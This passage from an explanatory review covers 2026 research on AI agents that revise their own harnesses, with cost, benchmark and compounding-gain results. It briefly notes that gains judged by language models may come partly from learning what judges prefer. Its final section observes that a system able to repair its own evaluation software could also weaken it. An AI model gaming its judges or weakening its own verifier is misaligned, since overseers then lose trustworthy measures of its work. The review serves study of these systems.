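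Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Pro*, try to avoid this by searching the traces for waste as well as mistakes. For each harness, their system writes one plan that emphasises lower cost, another that emphasises better performance and a third that balances the two. It rejects any version that passes fewer tests than the original, and any version that another beats on both cost and performance. The surviving harnesses adjust the amount of reasoning to the task and shorten tool output.

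The version that emphasised performance solved 2.0 percentage points more tasks than an earlier improvement method on three benchmarks with GPT-5.5, and it cost 26.1% less per task. That cost covers running the finished harness but excludes the search that produced it. If a search cost 2,000 euros and saved 10 cents per request, it would take 20,000 requests to recover the money.

A search can also be cheaper if it compares fewer versions. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the agent once per round and have a language model judge whether the new result is better than the previous one. On 30 invented research tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 beat a more expensive setting after a few rounds, at up to 60% lower cost. Language models also judged the final results, so part of the improvement may come from learning what such judges prefer. Pan and colleagues found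 that such judges were too lenient and often accepted faulty work, and had a model write fixed tests instead.

### Tasks with less informative failures

A failed software test often helps locate the fault, but a robot that fails to put a cup on a shelf may receive only a record of which movements were possible and a final result. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested harness revision on simulated tasks of this kind, in which an agent had to move around rooms or handle objects.

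The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 66.0% of held-out navigation tasks with the original harness and 75.3% with revised ones. In object handling, its success rate rose from 26.4% to 39.4%. These are the best results from ten rounds, so they are somewhat optimistic.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5 to rewrite the harness once, using example tasks but no traces. Its version scored 67.7% in navigation and 27.8% in object handling, so the traces seem to have helped much more with object handling than with navigation. The traces also led to more specific rules. The one-time rewrites gave general advice, such as changing strategy after getting stuck, while the harness developed from traces abandons the rest of a plan when something blocks a movement, avoids that direction and plans again from the new view.

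A change that helps with one kind of task can interfere with another. To build a single harness for several kinds of task, Lee, Kim and colleagues compare the runs that a revision repaired with those it spoiled. They look for a visible condition that separates the two groups, then apply the revision only where that condition holds. The shop could use the same method if a stricter date check prevented late refunds but also blocked valid warranty claims.

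### Whether gains compound

Gains compound if an improved agent finds its next improvement more easily, or finds a larger one. Ursekar and colleagues provide indirect evidence against this by starting the search from harnesses of different quality. The last column of the table combines their starting scores and average gains:

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Share of gap closed | Average final score |
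|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Does not work | 0% | 31% | 31% |
| GAIA | Existing coding agent | 47.5% | 16% | 56% |
| GAIA | Research agent | 59.6% | 2% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench | Does not work | 0% | 31% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 13% | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench | Existing coding agent | 38.0% | 2% | 39% |

Searches that started from better harnesses gained less, even as a share of the remaining gap. On both benchmarks, searches that started from nothing also ended with a lower average score than an existing coding agent not adapted to the task. Large percentage gains from a minimal harness may therefore come partly from rediscovering what engineers already know.

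Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, followed the process more closely. Their agent searches for better computer programs and revises its own search methods as it goes. They gave it 21 tasks, with up to 100 attempts at each. For every revision, they examined the diagnosis, the new code, whether the agent activated and used that code, and what happened next. This detail can reveal faults that a score would hide. In one task, the agent had written a rule that was supposed to keep the best programs but kept the five worst. After correcting the rule, the agent recovered a discarded program that later led to the winning one.

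The pattern of progress varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Start | Best before first revision | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, speed relative to standard code | 0.99× | 0.99× | 19.35× |
| VGG16, speed relative to standard code | 0.97× | 1.58× | 3.29× |
| Reordering data for a language model, score | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.737 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square, total radius | 0.960 | 2.615 | 2.635 |

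On the LayerNorm task, the agent traced seven of its first eight failures to how the test software handled an indented import statement. It then produced a program about 16 times as fast as the standard one. On the circle problem, it made nearly all its progress before changing its search methods.

On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But that revision typically came after only four attempts, so most of the progress would probably have come later even if the revision had no effect. Ahmed and colleagues say they can't estimate the effect of any single revision, because they ran each task once and the revisions interacted. The complete system beat three other search methods on all ten programming-contest tasks, by an average of 20.5% over the best of them, but lost to two of them on the circle problem.

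Several searches stopped improving for long periods. In one, the total radius of the circles rose by less than 0.0001 over 17 attempts, until the agent began to store the best arrangement as data that later attempts could reuse. Two other mathematical searches stalled for 35 and 41 attempts, then improved after a revision. The revisions may have ended these plateaus, but lucky attempts could also have done so. Rerunning each search several times with and without its revision could settle the question.

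None of this shows that a revised agent is better at revising itself. Self-Harness proposes each edit while running under its current harness, so an earlier edit could in principle improve a later proposal. A direct test would give the original and final versions of the agent the same traces and compare the edits they produce. The closest evidence is from Hyperagents, where a rewriting program that had improved on earlier tasks made progress on a new task, while the original program typically made none.

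Ursekar and colleagues' results suggest that when an agent improves other agents, its model matters more than its harness. Developers' own coding harnesses did no better than one shared alternative, winning 10 comparisons and losing 10, and against another they won 6 and lost 13. Newer models were generally better at the task than earlier releases, with considerable gains over eight months. If this holds more widely, an agent that can change only its harness will have limited influence over how fast it improves.

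### What stays fixed

Most of these systems change only the harness, not the model, the tasks or the verifier. Researchers need the tasks and verifier to stay the same to measure progress, since a higher score means little if the test has become easier. But keeping the same model limits what the agent can achieve, because better instructions can't supply every ability the model lacks.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest a way to tell when a new harness might help. If the model finds the right solution in its reasoning, or succeeds in at least one of several reruns, the harness may have caused the failure by losing information or rejecting a valid command. If the tools work and the information is available but every rerun fails, the system should stop trying to repair the harness. The shop could test this on order 5127 by rerunning the order ten times and checking whether the agent ever counts from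 the delivery date.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that trains the model's weights, edits the harness and repairs the software that evaluates the results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as Meta-Harness on sorting texts, without a separate frontier model to propose the changes. But a system that can repair its evaluation might also weaken it, so people need another test that the system can't edit.

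The term "self-improvement" fits Self-Harness better than Meta-Harness because in Self-Harness the model that made the mistakes also proposes the corrections. In Meta-Harness, a different model usually writes them, as at Meituan. But even in Self-Harness, people chose the tasks, supplied the tests, wrote the rule for accepting edits and decided which parts of the harness the model could change. A shop that used such a system would still need to collect past requests with known correct decisions.
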